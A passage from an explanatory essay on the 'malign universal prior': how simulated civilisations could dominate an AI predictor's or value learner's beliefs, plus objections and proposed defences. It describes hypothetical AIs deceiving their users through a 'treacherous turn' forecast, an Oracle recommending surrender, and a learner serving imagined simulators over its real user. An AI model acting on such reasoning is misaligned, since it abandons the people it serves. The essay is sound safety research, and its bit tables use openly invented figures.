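Nobody has measured any of these quantities, but Xu points out that the argument requires only one universe whose program is short compared with the other programs that predict the learner's input equally well. It doesn't require most civilisations to be simple or interested in us.

### A bit budget

The table compares the two hypotheses for a learner with one camera. It splits the bridge rule into a pointer to the right place and a conversion of what is there into bits. All the numbers are invented. They give a difference of 100 bits, the saving Kosoy used as an illustration in her interview with Filan.

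| What the program must specify | Ordinary hypothesis (invented bits) | Simulation hypothesis (invented bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Laws of physics | 200 (ours) | 100 (the simulators') |
| Starting conditions | 50 (ours) | 50 (the simulators') |
| Bridge rule: pointer | 250 | 20 |
| Bridge rule: conversion into bits | 150 | 10 |
| That the simulators choose our universe | none | 250 |
| That they choose this camera | none | 120 |
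| Total | 650 | 550 |

With these numbers, the learner assigns odds of 2<sup>100</sup> to 1, or about 10<sup>30</sup> to 1, to being in a simulation. The factory's learner would go on making antibiotics only if the human's stakes were about 10<sup>30</sup> times the muman's.

The laws and starting conditions of our universe add 250 bits to each total. The ordinary hypothesis has to specify them directly, and if the simulators choose universes according to their simplicity, the simulation hypothesis needs the same number of bits to specify that they chose ours. More complicated physics would lengthen both programs equally, so it wouldn't change which one is shorter.

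Excluding those 250 shared bits, the ordinary hypothesis needs 400 bits to find and read the camera. The simulation hypothesis needs 300, of which 150 specify the simulators' universe, 30 specify where and how to read their message, and 120 specify which camera they chose. It needs none for the lens and sensor, because simulators who had chosen a working camera could figure out how it converts light into numbers.

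If the simulators' universe took 250 bits to describe instead of 150, the two hypotheses would be equally long. At Xu's upper estimate of 1,000 bytes, or 8,000 bits, the simulation hypothesis would be so much longer than an ordinary hypothesis of 650 bits that the learner would give it almost no weight.

The simulators' choice of camera matters just as much. If they picked a spot in our universe at random, with no preference for important decisions, specifying that spot would take 250 bits, as the physical pointer does, and the simulation hypothesis would total 680 bits. The ordinary hypothesis would be 30 bits shorter and about a billion times as probable. So in this budget, a short bridge rule isn't enough to make the learner believe in simulators. The simulators must also ignore places where nothing important happens, so that specifying the camera takes fewer bits.

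Cole Wyeth's 2025 post *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* arrives at a similar comparison. Wyeth had rejected the argument because the simulators, too, have to specify which planet they are imitating. He now thinks that most of this information adds no bits, since the simulators would consider only planets with life. He could not tell whether the laws of the simulators' universe take more bits to specify than a pointer to our planet does.

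### Counting simulations

Wyeth quotes a different calculation by Wei Dai, who commented on Wyeth's earlier work, in which the simulators need no shorter bridge rule. Wei Dai considers two universes with the same laws of physics but different starting conditions. One contains Predictoria, a planet where someone is using the universal prior. The other has been colonised by Adversaria, a civilisation that can run a trillion simulations of Predictoria at once. To keep the comparison simple, he supposes that each simulation is a full-scale physical reconstruction of the planet, with hidden nanobots that can influence crucial events. These reconstructions resemble the "zoos" that aliens might build to mislead a predictor.

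Write $K(x)$ for the length of the shortest program that outputs $x$, and $K(x \mid y)$ for its length when $y$ is already available. The length of the hypothesis for the real Predictoria is then

$$K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{Predictoria's start} \mid \text{laws}) + K(\text{pointer to Predictoria} \mid \dots),$$

and the length of the hypothesis for one of the reconstructions is

$$K(\text{laws}) + K(\text{Adversaria's start} \mid \text{laws}) + K(\text{pointer to the reconstruction} \mid \dots).$$

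The laws are the same whether the planet is the real Predictoria or a reconstruction. The starting conditions should be about equally simple, because neither set has to include life, nanobots or a plan to deceive anyone. Those all develop later as the laws run. Each pointer picks out one planet in a universe. Wei Dai concludes that the real Predictoria and any single reconstruction have roughly the same weight.

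The number of reconstructions then determines the outcome. If a pointer is a set of coordinates, every reconstruction has its own pointer of about the same length, and each pointer gives another program that fits the learner's observations. Together, a trillion such programs have a trillion times the weight of one, which is about the advantage a single program would gain by being 40 bits shorter.

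Wei Dai adds the condition that civilisations like Adversaria must not be much rarer than civilisations like Predictoria. If only one in a thousand civilisations that reach our stage built reconstructions, the odds in favour of a simulation would fall from a trillion to one to a billion to one, which would still make a simulation far more likely than not.

On this accounting, giving the learner a ready-made description of its camera would shorten the ordinary bridge rule but wouldn't help, because the reconstructed planets contain the same cameras and the description would shorten both hypotheses. The comparison between them depends on how many civilisations would build such planets and how many copies they would make. Physics and computer science alone can't answer either question.

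### Simple in pixels, contrived in physics

Measuring simplicity the Cartesian way leads to strange beliefs even without simulators. In Kosoy's towel example, the agent considers the hypothesis that a constant of nature changes whenever all its pixels are black, as they would be if a towel covered its camera. Suppose this exception takes 20 bits to specify (another invented number). The agent then gives the hypothesis about a millionth of the weight of ordinary physics, which is far too much for the idea that a towel can alter the laws of nature.

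Stating the same exception in physical terms would require specifying which camera triggers it. By the table's numbers, this takes another 400 bits, since the laws of physics do not single out any camera. The exception would then have a weight of 2<sup>−420</sup> relative to ordinary physics. The Cartesian agent does not need these extra bits because its hypothesis already contains a bridge rule that outputs the pixels, and the exception can refer to that output.

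A 20-bit exception could change many different things, so many exceptions have about this length. Kosoy and Appel conclude that an agent of this kind would be very uncertain about what follows any event that is simple to describe in terms of its own observations. A blackout in which nothing unusual happened would rule out the exceptions for blackouts, but not those for the first all-white picture.

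Wyeth changed his mind about Christiano's argument because of a related defect in Solomonoff's method. The method doesn't assume that a computer is running it, so it would give a low probability to running inside a robot. People take for granted that anything that reasons about our universe is part of it. A predictor without this assumption treats it as an extraordinary coincidence that its observations come from a camera attached to a powerful machine, and favors hypotheses that would explain the coincidence.

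The learner might believe in simulators because they would explain why it is this particular agent. Kosoy told Filan that on the ordinary hypothesis, it is "just a completely random fact" that the AI is this agent and not a clump of dust. On the simulation hypothesis, the reason is that the attackers wanted to influence this agent.

In a review posted under Xu's *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign*, Kosoy used a story to explain why a learner might believe in simulators. A highly intelligent being wakes up without memories inside a chalk circle, where seven wizards have summoned it to save their world. It soon masters the laws of this world, and none of them suggests a simulation. But it can't explain why it is the summoned being rather than a milkmaid or some water in the sea. So it studies which civilisations tend to arise in simple universes and what they tend to want, a subject Kosoy calls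 metacosmology. It finds that many of them would simulate a world like this one from exactly its point of view. It concludes that they are its real summoners and starts doing what they want.

Kosoy was objecting to Xu's suggestion that the problem comes from a peculiarity of the universal prior, which allows a program any amount of running time. The being in her story reasons about what other universes would probably contain, as a physicist might reason about the interior of a star, without running any of them from beginning to end. Kosoy thinks any powerful agent would be vulnerable if it preferred simple explanations, had Cartesian hypotheses and could reason well enough about metacosmology. The last condition is demanding because, as Kosoy and Appel acknowledge, the agent would have to predict the simulators' motives in some detail to know what they wanted it to do.

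### Taking control of a forecast

A pure predictor has no values to infer, but people act on its forecasts, so simulators who dominate its beliefs can influence those people.

Xu gives the example of deciding which program to write and run next. Suppose a company uses a predictor to forecast the program its researchers would design after a year of work, so that it can run the program today. The predictor has been right about everything for ten years, because the ordinary hypothesis and the simulation hypothesis have agreed. This time, the simulators write down a program that serves their own purposes. The ordinary hypothesis still predicts the design the researchers would have produced, but the odds against it are 2<sup>100</sup> to 1, so it has no noticeable effect on the forecast. The company runs the simulators' program. In Xu's phrase, the simulators have managed to "break into" our universe.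 They could also have made the predictor forecast a message that would manipulate whoever read it.

The universal prior's accuracy guarantee would not prevent this. It limits the predictor's total error over its lifetime, where an event that the predictor gave probability 2<sup>−n</sup> counts as $n$ bits of error. If the true hypothesis is 650 bits long, the total cannot exceed 650 bits. A forecast that gives the researchers' real design a probability of 2<sup>−100</sup> adds 100 bits. So the guarantee allows up to six such failures, at any time.

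This record would be excellent for most purposes, such as forecasting the temperature every day for ten years, but Kosoy and Appel point out that wrong predictions can be rare and still important. Simulators can predict the weather correctly on thousands of days and still gain influence by being wrong about one program. Christiano calls the moment of the wrong prediction the treacherous turn, and describes the simulators as giving up some of their weight in the prior to gain that influence.

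Xu argues that a program can predict correctly for ten years and then give a false answer without containing an instruction to switch, so it need not be longer than one that is always right. The program specifies a universe, the universe produces agents, and the agents decide to be accurate until a lie is worth telling. Wyeth thinks a complete hypothesis must still include some information about when the simulators intervene, but he expects this to take few bits at a pivotal moment, because pivotal moments have short descriptions.

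Suppose the company happens to delay running the program, and the researchers finish their year of work with a design that differs from the forecast. The predictor then rejects every simulation that supplied the false design, but not those in which nobody has interfered yet. Wei Dai suggests that Adversaria could stop each simulation soon after interfering in it and use the same computers to start a new one, based on a Predictoria that has seen no interference so far. The simulations' combined weight would then not fall as the predictor gathered more evidence of a normal world, and the odds would be the same at the next important decision.

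## How strong are the objections to the simulation argument?

Christiano's simulators write their message wherever a short program is most likely to read it. One critic argued in a detailed reply to his 2016 post that the simulators could never find such a place, and that hypotheses containing them therefore make up only a small part of the universal prior.

The critic describes a program as a machine with several tapes. The simulators' universe unfolds on work tapes, which the machine reads and rewrites. It writes its predictions to a separate output tape that it cannot read, so nothing on that tape affects the universe and the inhabitants can never observe it. For every machine that outputs 1 in some situation, an equally short one runs the same universe but outputs 0. The critic concludes that the inhabitants would have no idea how to make the machine predict what they wanted, and that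 writing in a special-looking spot in their universe would work no better than writing anywhere else.

Christiano accepts that the inhabitants can't discover which machine they are in, but thinks they don't need to. Suppose they want a camera's stream to continue with a 1. They send the whole stream so far, followed by a 1, as a burst of very energetic photons, with one frequency for 1 and another for 0. A machine that reads the frequencies as intended matches the camera's past stream and then predicts a 1. A machine that swaps them reverses every bit, so it fails to match the camera from the start, and the learner rejects it long before it could predict a 0.

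That deals with the symmetry between 0 and 1, but the simulators' weight still depends on how many machines would read such a message. Christiano supposed, for illustration, that one in 2<sup>1000</sup> of the ways to read output from a universe would read a particular camera on Earth, and that one in 2<sup>600</sup> would read the highest-energy events, which an advanced civilisation could control. This would give the simulators a lead of 400 bits, minus the bits needed to specify which camera they imitate. They could also send the message in many ways at once.

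The critic doubted that sensible beings would spend anything on such a gamble. Christiano replied that they needn't be very keen. If the simulation hypothesis starts with 1,000 times the weight of the ordinary hypothesis, it has 99.9 per cent of the total. If the simulators are half as likely to try, it still has 99.8 per cent.

Nobody actually runs all the programs in the universal prior, so the simulators may exist only as something a learner reasons about. Whether such beings have any reason to do what the learner expects is a question for decision theory. Christiano concedes that the whole argument fails if none of them would act as the learner expects.

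### What does it cost to specify an important stream?

A participant in another discussion objected that a program containing a deceiver must be longer than one for the true stream, because it has to specify both the stream and the deceiver. Christiano replied that the deceiver supplies some of this information. If only one stream in a quadrillion is worth influencing, simulators who pick at random from the streams worth influencing save about 50 bits compared with a program that has to pick from all streams.

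The objector answered that if a stream is important, there must be a simple reason, and a program could use that reason to find the stream without any simulators. Christiano disagreed. He said that a camera a robot uses to make decisions is more important than other spots on Earth but no easier to describe, and that a program would need many bits to define "important".

The critic who described the tapes thought such a program might be quite short. It would run many universes, look for places where somebody uses the universal prior to make an important decision, and output the data that arrives there. The program would have the simulators' advantage in choosing a camera, but would contain nobody waiting to deceive the learner. A value learner that believed this hypothesis would correctly trace its user's keystrokes to a person in a physical world.

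The critic estimated the length of both programs, and gave wide ranges for every figure.

| What the program must specify | Critic's estimate (bits) | Range (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Intelligent life emerges | 18 | 10–50 |
| The program has not yet begun its output | 18 | 10–30 |
| The inhabitants guess correctly which output they control | 40 | 18–150 |
| They decide to imitate important streams | 15 | 8–35 |
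| They later decide to deceive | 5 | 1–12 |
| Total for the simulators | 96 | |
| Direct search for important streams | 30 | 18–100 |

On these figures the direct search is 66 bits shorter, so it has about 7 × 10<sup>19</sup> times the weight of the simulators.

Christiano thought the first three rows overstated how many bits the simulators need. If a program can search through universes for important decisions, another program can search through them for a signal that the inhabitants built to be found, and he expects a deliberate signal to be much easier to specify than an important decision. The critic agreed that this would remove a significant number of bits, and tentatively put the two kinds of search within 8 to 15 bits of each other. The last two steps, the decisions to imitate and to deceive, still add 20 bits to the simulators' total, which assumes that one civilisation in a million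 would try. Christiano called that surprisingly low but not totally indefensible.

The dispute began with the claim that simulators could do nothing useful and ended as a disagreement over a few tens of bits of length. That difference is small by the standards of the subject, but it decides the outcome, and neither side had a way to measure the lengths. If simulators were 20 bits longer than their rival, a learner would give them less than a millionth of the rival's weight, and if they were 20 bits shorter, the learner would be almost certain of them.

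### Would rival simulators cancel out?

Another objection is that the simulators would gain too little from influencing our beliefs to justify the effort. They would have to simulate all kinds of universes to find the ones they cared about, and they would compete with many other civilisations that wanted different things.

Christiano replies that the competition works like a market. If few civilisations try to influence the prior, each gains a great deal, so more will try. The effort stops being worthwhile only when so many have joined that they account for most of the weight. Competition therefore limits what each civilisation gains, but it doesn't make the learner put most of its weight on the ordinary hypothesis.

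Christiano was less confident about how much computation the simulations would need. Some streams might be predictable only by simulating history exactly, which could take more computation than the simulators can manage. The universal prior doesn't penalize running time, so the ordinary hypothesis would predict such a stream better and could eventually outweigh the simulation hypothesis. Christiano allowed that the true prior, once updated on real data, might be harmless for this reason. But he didn't think this would help an agent that can only reason about the prior, because the agent could not tell an exact history from an approximate one any better than the simulators could.

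Competition between simulators matters more to a value learner than to a predictor, because the learner acts on the probability of each goal, not on the total probability of being in a simulation. Suppose the factory's learner believes with probability 8/9 that it is in a simulation, but divides this equally among twenty civilisations whose mumans each want a different product. Each of those products has a probability of about 4 per cent and antibiotics have 11 per cent, so the learner makes antibiotics. This protection disappears if the learner thinks a simulation is far more likely. At odds of 2<sup>100</sup> to 1, the mumans would have to want about 10<sup>30</sup> different products before antibiotics became the most probable goal.

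The civilisations might also cooperate. Christiano expects them to agree, without ever communicating, to use their influence to promote some compromise between their values. He acknowledges that few people share this view.

### Can the simulators understand a prior they cannot compute?

The pseudonymous blogger nostalgebraist raised an objection based on computability rather than bit counting. Nobody can compute the universal prior exactly, including the simulators, who live inside programs. They are supposed to search other universes for people who use the prior, but a program cannot simulate a universe where people use the exact prior. It can simulate people who use a computable substitute, but what the simulators learn from them may not show how to influence anyone who uses the exact prior.

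A practical substitute would also give little weight to slow programs, because its users need answers within their lifetimes. A program that runs a whole universe until life evolves, then waits for that life to simulate other universes, is extremely slow. The simulators would therefore have hardly any influence over practical substitutes, though they would still influence the universal prior itself, which can't be computed.

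Timing is a further problem. If the substitute considers every short program, one of them is the simulators' own universe. To learn what the substitute predicts, the simulators would have to simulate someone who is simulating them, and each layer runs more slowly than the one outside it. By the time the innermost copy reached the moment the simulators wanted to influence, that moment would be far in their past.

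The main reply is that people often exploit systems they couldn't reproduce. Suppose a government recruits ten experts to advise it. One of them can guess which signals the government will use to decide whom to trust, and where the other nine are weak. She can use this to make the government take her more seriously without building a copy of it that includes all ten experts. A chess program cannot calculate everything its opponent might think about it, but it can play well while treating moves deep in the game as random. The simulators might likewise reason about a learner in general terms, without running it step by step.

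Nostalgebraist answered that an approximation is safe only if the error stays small, and gave an example from fluid dynamics. A very thin layer of air next to an aircraft's wing behaves differently from the air around it, and an engineer who ignores the layer because it is thin will badly miscalculate the forces on the wing. Simulators who approximate the prior face a similar risk, because they must imagine other simulators who use a rougher approximation, who in turn imagine others who use an even rougher one. Nobody has shown that the errors don't grow from one level to the next.

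The defender who had proposed the ten experts agreed that this was the crux and thought the errors were probably harmless, but was not extremely confident.

A third participant pointed out that simulators who could foresee their own message might then send a different one, making the forecast false. Theorists can avoid this contradiction by allowing the forecast to be random, but then it might contain no information, and the simulators would be sending noise. The defender thought a random forecast could still be informative. For example, if only two of 2<sup>100</sup> possible messages are consistent with being foreseen, the forecast narrows the choice by 99 bits. Both wanted a mathematical model of the situation but did not have one.

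A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* proposed avoiding the problem by replacing the universal prior with a computable one that includes only programs below a certain length and running time. Another commenter replied that the computable prior has the same kind of limit on total error as the original, which still allows a few errors at carefully chosen moments. A time limit would also usually exclude our own universe, which takes an enormous amount of computation to simulate. The learner would then lose the ordinary hypothesis along with the simulators, and would rely on whatever fast program predicted well, which might be a predictor with its own goals. The first commenter was content with this, because science also works with fast approximations.

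Nostalgebraist's objection works well against simulators who manipulate the exact prior by searching for people who use it. It has less force when the learner never runs the programs in the prior but reasons about which civilisations probably exist, like the amnesiac being in Kosoy's chalk circle. Such a learner is computable, so simulators could run it, and it could give weight to a slow universe without waiting for that universe's program to run.

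### Wyeth's list of demands

Wyeth now thinks the argument has no obvious logical flaw, but he still doubts that any universe meets its requirements. His 2025 post lists six things that the simulators' universe, Adversaria, would need.

Its physics must be simple, and intelligent life must evolve from it. A program with intelligence written in by hand would gain nothing, because pointing directly at the learner's camera would take fewer bits. Life must also evolve fairly quickly, because a very late starting time could take many bits to describe. Wyeth credits this problem to Abram Demski, another researcher on the foundations of AI.

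Xu responded to the problem of late times by noting that some enormous numbers have short descriptions. Another participant in these debates suggested that the program could wait for a short trigger pattern that would almost never arise by accident. The inhabitants could think for as long as they liked and then produce the pattern. Wyeth is wary of such simple solutions because they tend to involve writing some of the intelligence into the program by hand again.

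The inhabitants must then have plenty of spare computing power and care a lot about influencing universes they can never visit. Wyeth suspects that this desire rests on a philosophical mistake. Finally, they may have to coordinate with every other civilisation attempting the same thing, which would be hard if none of them can compute the prior they are all trying to influence.

On our side, our universe must also be computable, and preferably simple, or the simulators would need far more simulations to include it, and the learner must be able to work out what the simulators want.

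If the six demands on Adversaria were independent, and an otherwise suitable universe had a one in ten chance of meeting each, together they would make the simulation hypothesis about 20 bits more complex. This would hardly matter if the hypothesis had a lead of 100 bits, but it would be enough to settle the dispute between Christiano and his critic. A demand that no simple universe could meet would defeat the simulation argument, but Wyeth's list includes no proof that any of the six is impossible for a simple universe to meet. He concludes that Adversaria starts with no drastic advantage over other hypotheses and loses weight over time.

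### Does an uneventful history count against simulators?

Adversaria is supposed to interfere, so a learner that believes in it should expect something strange after each pivotal moment. Each time nothing strange happens, the learner has slightly more reason to doubt the Adversaria hypothesis.

Wyeth adds that pivotal moments must become rarer, because he expects them to have short descriptions and the number of short descriptions is limited. Only about two million are 20 bits long or less. So a learner that has come through most of its pivotal moments undisturbed should eventually conclude that it isn't in an interfering simulation. Wyeth regards this as fairly clear but says it doesn't refute the argument, because the process is slow. The learner might fear Adversaria for many years, especially around important decisions.

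How quickly moments without interference count against the simulation hypothesis depends on how soon the learner expects the simulators to interfere. Suppose it expects them to interfere at exactly one of 1,000 pivotal moments, each equally likely. After 500 moments without interference, the hypothesis has lost half its weight, which is one bit. After 999, it has lost about ten bits, so if it began 100 bits ahead, it is still about 90 bits ahead. If the learner instead expects interference with probability one half at each pivotal moment, the hypothesis loses one bit every time nothing happens, and the 100-bit lead is gone after 100 moments. This kind of evidence is therefore weak against patient simulators, and if Wei Dai is right that they could keep restarting their simulations from an undisturbed world, it may not count against them at all.

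None of this affects the muman hypothesis, because it never predicted an interruption. Wyeth's point applies to simulators who change the future, such as those who make the learner expect its user to ask for cubes next year, but not to simulators who only change what the user's behaviour means.

However, Mu must keep simulating the learner's world for as long as it wants cubes, unless it can get what it wants from a single irreversible command. If Mu stopped after the factory's first order for cubes, the hypothesis would predict no further input, and the next camera frame would refute it.

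### Is it an attack or a sound inference?

For a long time Wyeth thought that "attack" was the wrong word, because he considered the universal prior a good way to form beliefs. He reasoned that if it gives a high probability to our being in a simulation, and to interference by whoever runs it, we should too. An agent that acts on this belief would then have been persuaded by the evidence, not hijacked.

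He gave up this view at a conference on agent foundations, after talking with Demski, Kosoy and others. Sam Eisenstat finally convinced him that the method has a real defect because it fails to predict that it is running on a computer.

Wyeth compares the result to an argument for intelligent design, addressed to someone who believes that mind and matter are separate. The argument is that this person was unlikely to be a thinking being instead of a rock, so perhaps another thinking being created the universe and takes a personal interest in them. They should therefore find out what the creator wants and do it, or the creator might overturn the natural order to punish them. Wyeth shortens this to "I think, therefore God exists" and notes that Descartes attempted something similar.

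The argument's first step is to treat the fact that we are thinking beings rather than rocks as needing a special explanation. Most people can see that it doesn't, because only a thinking being could ask the question. Wyeth once assumed that Solomonoff's method would also give the argument little weight, because adding God makes the hypothesis longer. He now thinks it would give the argument more weight than people do. If so, a learner that uses the method and comes to assign high probability to simulators has made a mistake that people don't make, and we can't defend its conclusion as just good reasoning.

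### The argument without the universal prior

That reply works only if the belief in simulators comes from a defect in Solomonoff's method. *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case* (Matolcsi, 2024) argues that the universal prior is not essential to the simulation argument, and presents a version based on the more familiar idea that simulated observers may outnumber real ones.

Humanity has built an Oracle, a superintelligent machine that honestly predicts the consequences of decisions. A neighbouring alien civilisation demands some territory. People ask the Oracle how likely their President is, ten years later, to approve of how they handled the crisis if they go to war, and how likely if they give in.

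On any normal calculation, humanity would win the war and the President would be pleased. But the Oracle reasons that pivotal decisions like this are rare in the real world, and that a civilisation could simulate millions of them with little computation, since it would need to simulate only the Oracle and its input. The Oracle concludes that it is probably in a simulation, and that the simulation's likely purpose is to influence real Oracles that reason this way. It works out that the aliens' values are more common among civilisations than ours. It expects the simulators to show it a satisfied President if it recommends surrender and a dissatisfied one if it recommends war, so it predicts that the President will approve of surrender.

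This reasoning doesn't depend on program length. Simulators could live in a universe much like ours and run more simulations. Matolcsi says in a footnote that it therefore doesn't matter whether life can evolve in very simple programs or whether anyone can compute the universal prior, because the Oracle only needs to make reasonable guesses about what exists. If he is right, most objections about bits and computability apply only to Christiano's version.

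Matolcsi's version also makes it harder to accuse the Oracle of bad reasoning, since many philosophers take the simulation argument seriously. But an Oracle with sound beliefs can still fail the people it serves. In the story, a farmer whose land has gone to the aliens asks the Oracle why anyone would simulate a poor farmer's life in such detail just to influence an Oracle. The Oracle agrees that this would be a valid point if the farmer existed. The farmer has evidence that he exists, but the Oracle doesn't have access to it because it has received only one sentence from him.

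The user of a value learner is in the farmer's position. If she wants antibiotics, she knows it, and so she knows that she isn't a muman who secretly wants steel cubes. The learner has only her keystrokes as evidence, and a muman would have produced the same ones. It could weigh that evidence perfectly and still serve someone else. So even if Wyeth's earlier view of the prior had been right, she would have good reason to call the result an attack.

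The generalised argument also has a problem in an infinite universe, which contains infinitely many real Oracles and infinitely many simulated ones. The Oracle cannot work out which are more common without some rule for weighting them. Matolcsi therefore returns to the universal prior, which gives each moment in each universe more weight the shorter the program needed to specify it. He adopts this rule because he has nothing better, though he finds it very strange that an experience should count for more if it happens beside something conspicuous, such as the hottest object in the known universe.

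The rule also affects how much the simulators gain by running more simulations. By Wei Dai's accounting, a trillion reconstructed planets have a trillion times the weight of one. In the comments under his own post, Wyeth denies that a civilisation gets anything like this factor. Who is right depends on how a program picks out a simulation. Wei Dai's factor holds if the program uses coordinates in space. If it uses a serial number ("reconstruction number 512"), that number takes about 40 bits to pick out one simulation in a trillion, which cancels the advantage of having a trillion copies.

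Wyeth at first rejected Matolcsi's version, commenting that its arguments were too informal and that intuitive estimates of program length are easy to get wrong. But he thought it had correctly generalised the idea of a malign prior and had made clear that none of the essential steps relied on a reliable calculation. He later linked to the 2025 post in which he changed his mind, where he told a commenter that his obstacles should also apply to many other versions of the argument.

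One objection applies to every version of the argument. A commenter under Matolcsi's post argued that the simulation hypothesis is compatible with anything we might observe, so an agent can learn nothing about the simulators' values from the fact that it is in a simulation. Almost any civilisation would want more computing power, whatever its aims, so the fact that it built simulations is little evidence of those aims. Matolcsi replied that a superintelligent machine with plenty of computing power could infer something about which values are common, and that even a little information would be enough. The commenter expected this inference to be extremely hard, perhaps impossible, and both recognised that they disagreed on this point.

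This matters a lot for fabricated users, because a learner with no idea what Mu wants will keep making antibiotics if the stakes are equal. But simulators with different values may agree about some actions. Matolcsi suggests they would all want us to hand power to an AI that estimates what the possible simulators value and then serves those values. A learner could conclude that its user wanted this even if it knew nothing about steel cubes.

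## Can the learner ignore or filter out simulators?

Matolcsi, whose fictional Oracle gave away territory to please simulators, thinks he is probably in a simulation too, but recommends doing nothing about it. In *“The Solomonoff Prior is Malign” is a special case*, he gives a decent chance that his world will end soon after he finishes writing, perhaps with a thank-you message in the sky. He would still refuse a $100 bet on seeing the message, because money is worthless if his world is about to end but he could do some good with it if the world is real.

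A learner could follow the same rule and act as if nobody were simulating it. Under Wei Dai's updateless decision theory, an agent chooses the policy that had the highest expected utility before it observed anything, instead of updating its beliefs and then choosing an action. Every copy, real or simulated, will follow that policy, so the agent adds up what all of them would achieve.

Suppose a factory is run by a machine with a written goal of curing infections, and the odds are 8 to 1 that it is in a simulation. If it makes steel cubes there, the simulators will cure one ward of simulated patients. If it makes antibiotics in the ordinary world, it will cure 100 wards. The two choices are worth

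$$\text{antibiotics: } \tfrac{1}{9} \times 100 = 11.1, \qquad \text{cubes: } \tfrac{8}{9} \times 1 = 0.89.$$

The machine makes antibiotics, although it thinks it is probably in a simulation. Kosoy agreed and added that the reasoning doesn't require updateless decision theory. Ordinary expected utility gives the same answer as long as the machine's choices make much less difference in the simulation than outside it.

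Matolcsi expects simulated civilisations to make much less difference than real ones, because a real civilisation may come to control a large part of its universe, while a simulated one controls only what the simulators give it. He acknowledges in a footnote that simulators with a huge universe could run very large simulations or reward the people inside with resources outside the simulation, but replies that decisions made in that huge universe would then matter even more.

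A hundredfold difference in stakes would not offset odds of 2<sup>100</sup> to 1. Simulators could also raise the stakes on their side. A commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano’s malign prior argument* imagines an agent that worries that a demon will punish it with an almost unimaginably large loss of utility. Enormous numbers can have short descriptions, so a hypothesis needs few extra bits to include such a threat. If the agent's utility function has no upper or lower limit, the threat can outweigh everything in the ordinary world.

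### When the learner must infer the stakes

The machine with a written goal compares wards with wards, but a value learner has to compare what a human would gain from antibiotics with what a muman would gain from cubes, and it can't learn how to do that from observation. In the noisy-expert model, doubling both a person's rewards and the noise in their choices leaves their behaviour unchanged. The learner's estimate of how much is at stake must therefore come partly from its beliefs about who the user is, and those beliefs differ between the two hypotheses.

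Suppose the learner believes, under the simulation hypothesis, that the muman cares about cubes a thousand times as intensely as Mu's small simulation would suggest. The cubes are then worth 8/9 × 1,000, or about 889, compared with 11.1 for antibiotics. The designers could prevent this by giving every utility function the same range, from 0 to 1. But if each function reaches 1 when the factory makes the right product, the human's hundredfold advantage disappears too.

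A more careful designer might measure each function against the best outcome its owner could imagine anywhere. This would work against a muman who wants to fill a galaxy with cubes, because anything achievable in a small simulation would score close to 0. But Mu can choose what the muman wants, and a muman who would be fully satisfied with one shelf of cubes could still score 1 inside the simulation.

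The learner might instead interpret "act as if unsimulated" as an assumption about where its commands go. It assumes that it controls a real factory, but it still uses all its hypotheses to work out what the user wants. It therefore believes with probability 8/9 that the user wants cubes. The stakes are now 100 for either product, so they no longer favor antibiotics.

| How the learner treats the simulation | Expected utility of antibiotics | Expected utility of cubes |
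|---|---|---|
| It already knows its goal | 11.1 | 0.89 |
| It infers the goal, and believes the muman cares 1,000 times as much | 11.1 | 889 |
| It infers the goal, with every utility function running from 0 to 1 | 0.11 | 0.89 |
| It assumes a real factory, but infers the user's values from all hypotheses | 11.1 | 88.9 |
| It assumes a real factory, and infers the user's values from the ordinary hypothesis alone | 100 | 0 |

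The last row gives the designers what they want, but only because they have already removed the simulation hypothesis from the inference about values.

In her exchange with Christiano about the muman, Kosoy objected that Mu would attack this inference. Christiano agreed that updateless decision theory solves only some of the problems, because every credible proposal for recovering a utility function still relies on something like the universal prior. He also agreed that, for now, the problem would probably make any formal analysis of an AI fail. But he thought he and Kosoy might disagree about how severe it was and whether a deeper understanding would make it go away.

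The participant who had asked why Mu would trouble a learner outside the simulation thought such a learner could simply discount simulation hypotheses. Someone replied that it was unclear how to specify which hypotheses to discount, and the participant conceded that they had overlooked this difficulty.

### Giving the simulators no reason to try

Another commenter under *Changing my mind about Christiano's malign prior argument* wanted to remove the simulators' motive. The commenter argued that simulators will reproduce a learner's observations only if they expect to influence it, so a learner that would never do what they wanted would have no reason to believe they were simulating it. The commenter put the probability that simulators are simulating a learner, given that it ignores them, at zero.

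The reply was that an agent needs a model of its situation before any decision theory can tell it what to do, and that model comes from the prior. To the agent, a malign hypothesis looks like any other belief about the world. Its world model might be a black box that suddenly predicts disaster for most available actions, and the agent would see no simulators to defy. The two commenters did not agree on what it would mean for such an agent to ignore the simulators.

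A value learner that believes in the muman would also see no blackmail to resist, because the muman threatens nobody and the learner thinks that making cubes serves its user. Someone who refuses to give in to blackmail, by contrast, knows what they want and recognises that the blackmailer is trying to make them act against it. The learner's designers would have to build in the refusal, which again requires them to define what the learner should refuse to consider.

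### Defining a simulation

The rule "discard every hypothesis in which somebody computes the learner's observations" would be hard for the designers to apply, because programs in the universal prior aren't labelled by whether they contain such a simulator. Mu appears only after the program for its universe has run for an enormous time, and no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program will ever reach such a stage.

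The rule would also miss some simulators. On Wei Dai's reconstructed planets, cameras record real light, and the simulators use hidden nanobots to interfere. Nobody computes the observations, but the learner would be just as badly misled. A broader rule, such as "discard every world that contains a simulation of the learner", might exclude the true world, because the learner's own developers may have tested a copy of it on recorded data. Kosoy later proposed discarding hypotheses that contain hostile precursors, agents who could have prevented the AI from existing, but this requires a learner that can locate itself in the physical world.

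Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, doubts that programmers will have such fine control over what an AI considers. He points out that the human genome doesn't seem to build in one kind of bridge rule, and that if people have bridge rules at all, they emerge from a complicated interaction between learning algorithms, experience and feedback. Kosoy replied that programmers do control the hypotheses, because the specific code they write works well for some and badly for others. Both could be right, since a programmer can make a learner better at finding some kinds of explanation without being able to list the ones it will find.

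Kosoy has also suggested an "atheist prior", where the "gods" are simulators. The designers would first study which simulators are likely to exist and what they would want, which she calls metacosmology, and then use the results to build a prior that resists them. In the invented bit budget, the simulator hypothesis led by 100 bits. If the designers knew enough to subtract 150 bits from the score of every simulator hypothesis, the ordinary hypothesis would lead by 50.

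This lead might not last. Kosoy imagines that metacosmology could explain the precise values of some physical constants that nothing else explained. A constant measured to ten decimal digits contains about 33 bits of information. If the simulation hypothesis predicted two such constants that ordinary physics had to take as given, it would gain 66 bits and be 16 bits ahead again. The designers could avoid this by giving simulators zero probability, but then a mistake in their definition of simulators could permanently exclude the true hypothesis, since no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

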